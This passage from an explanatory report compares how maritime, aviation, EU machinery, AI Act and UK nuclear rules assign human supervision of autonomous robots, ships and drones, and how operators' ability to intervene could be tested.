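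The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products that remain under the high-risk rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Suppliers can keep selling a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless they significantly change its design. A supplier that retrains its defect detector in 2028 may therefore face duties that a competitor with an older, unchanged detector avoids.

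### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July, but governments can choose whether to apply it. It is written for cargo ships and the remote centres that control them. It does not cover underwater drones, though a government might apply it to an uncrewed surface vessel that carries one.

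The code says every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore. Remote operators should be able to understand what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it, with "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The code does not specify how much time is "ample". It also expects operators always to be ready to take over without risk to the outcome of the task. Operators cannot guarantee this, as the late takeovers in Cheng and colleagues' ferry simulation showed.

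The code is clearer than the Machinery Regulation about what happens when normal operation fails. A ship that leaves the limits it was designed for should enter a predefined fallback state, and the company must assess the risks of that state beforehand. Some ships may need several independent fallback states. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should stay in a fallback state until a secure link returns. These rules do not require the ship to stand still, so designers can choose whatever is safest in those waters.

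Under the code, remote operators should also take an active part in validating the system in realistic situations before it receives its certificates. If a centre has approval to control one ship and wants to add a second, the government may need to review that approval. Inspection companies could adopt this sensible precaution when they assign more robots to each operator. Software changes call for a review of how the company plans to run the ship, and major ones can require another survey.

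IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a binding version of the code and January 2032 for its entry into force. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. Before adopting it, governments plan a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code, and the committee was due to start designing this period in December 2026.

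### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. On 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version was still under federal review.

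The "operator" in this proposal is usually a company, which takes responsibility for its drones. It must appoint an operations supervisor, who has final authority over the safety of all its flights, according to the training firm Pilot Institute. *New FAA Regulations*, by Drone U, another training firm, describes the flight coordinator's role as tactical oversight.

At a company that inspects power lines, the flight coordinator would probably be the person watching the drone's screen. If the final rule keeps the proposed division of roles, the first person to see a problem may not have final authority. That could protect a junior employee from carrying all the blame, but it could also delay the response if the coordinator feels obliged to ask before acting. Companies should therefore let coordinators abort a flight without permission.

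### How Britain's nuclear regulator judges a safety argument

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the company that holds the site licence to argue that its arrangements are safe, and inspectors assess the argument against a set of general principles. ONR does not prescribe how to build or supervise a robot, so the company can choose a teleoperated robot, an autonomous one or something in between. The company must still justify everything its argument relies on, including people.

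One principle is that every human action necessary for safety should be analysed. Another is that safety should not depend on human intervention during the first 30 minutes of a fast-acting fault. A company that relied on an operator to steer a robot away from a safety-critical pipe within seconds would struggle to meet the second principle, and would need a barrier, a speed limit or an automatic stop instead.

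*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study commissioned by ONR, found the regulator's principles strong but said that inspectors would need new guidance to apply them to AI. The principles ask for two kinds of support for safety software: evidence that its makers developed it well, and an independent assessment of the result. That assessment should include a complete check of the final software. The study asks how anyone could completely check a system with so many possible inputs, or check a specification that exists only in the training data.

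The consultants also doubt that existing methods of estimating human error will carry over to learned systems. Operators may trust such a system too much or too little, and those who feel they have lost control may become stressed and intervene badly. Error rates should ideally come from experience, but there may be little of it for these tasks, and many simulators for machine learning were not built for safety-critical work. They cite self-driving cars to show how hard it is to justify handing control back to a person when automation fails. They also question whether 30 minutes is still a reasonable assumption.

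Like the RAIN white paper, which ONR staff helped write, the study is only advisory. It also assumes that the software stops learning before deployment, which makes the problem easier.

### What each rule asks of the people

| Rule | Who is responsible | Competence required | Evidence that people can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer for the design, supervisor for watching the machine | None in the definition of a supervisor | No trials with people in the clause on supervision |
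| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Developer for the design, user company for choosing who oversees the system | Necessary competence, training and authority | No required success rate |
| IMO code | Human master, on board or ashore | Governments may apply seafarers' training standards to remote staff | Operators take part in validation, but no required success rate |
| Proposed US drone rule | The company, with an operations supervisor as final authority | Training, experience or expertise, but no specific FAA certificate | Depends on the final rule |
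| UK nuclear principles | Holder of the site licence | The organisation must be capable of keeping its work safe | Analysis of every human action that safety depends on |

The nuclear approach comes closest to requiring the kind of evidence that staged faults provide. European lawmakers could require it too without departing from their usual methods. The same EU regulation requires makers of pesticide sprayers to carry out appropriate tests of how evenly their machines spray. It could also require makers of autonomous robots to test whether typical supervisors notice an alert and choose the right command.

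### Responsibility without the means to act

Regulators have good reasons to require a supervisor. A person can stop a robot for a reason its designers never considered, and some decisions have little to do with the robot's task. At sea, for example, the master has a legal duty to help people in distress. An inspection robot that passes an injured contractor may detect only an obstacle, whereas a supervisor would call an ambulance. Naming a responsible person also makes it harder for a company to run robots with nobody on duty.

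One objection to making a supervisor responsible is that the company may end up with somebody to blame but no better protection. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (da Luz, 2026) describes a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. The same could happen with robots. If a robot with a shifted camera walks into a valve without raising an alert, its supervisor has no realistic chance to prevent the damage, even if the job description makes them responsible for it.

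Blaming a person can also hide a design failure. The Predator crash in Arizona involved both a skipped checklist and a confusing pair of consoles, and a rule that covers only who was in command would not address the consoles.

As da Luz points out, the IMO code does not settle who is legally liable, but the records it requires would help investigators decide what a supervisor could have done. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both remote commands and automated decisions. Inspection companies would need to keep theirs for much longer, because a missed crack can stay hidden for years.

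The Machinery Regulation gives supervisors some protection by requiring the robot to perform its own safety functions. If a robot hits someone because its obstacle detection failed, investigators should look first at the design. The requirement does not protect an operator blamed for a stranded robot or a wrong reading.

A fairer arrangement would tie responsibility to test results. Suppose a site's operators recovered from 58 of 60 staged faults in which the robot was visibly stuck, but noticed only 4 of 20 shifted cameras. The site could reasonably hold operators responsible for responding to a stuck robot, but the company and its supplier would need a way to detect shifted cameras that doesn't rely on operators.

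For the IMO's trial period, da Luz recommends testing transfers of command, weak links, competing alerts and overrides under time pressure, as well as counting accident-free voyages. Near misses and failed interventions would show where a master has formal control but cannot exercise it in practice. Owners of inspection robots could start collecting the same information now, since none of these rules prevents them from doing more than the law requires.
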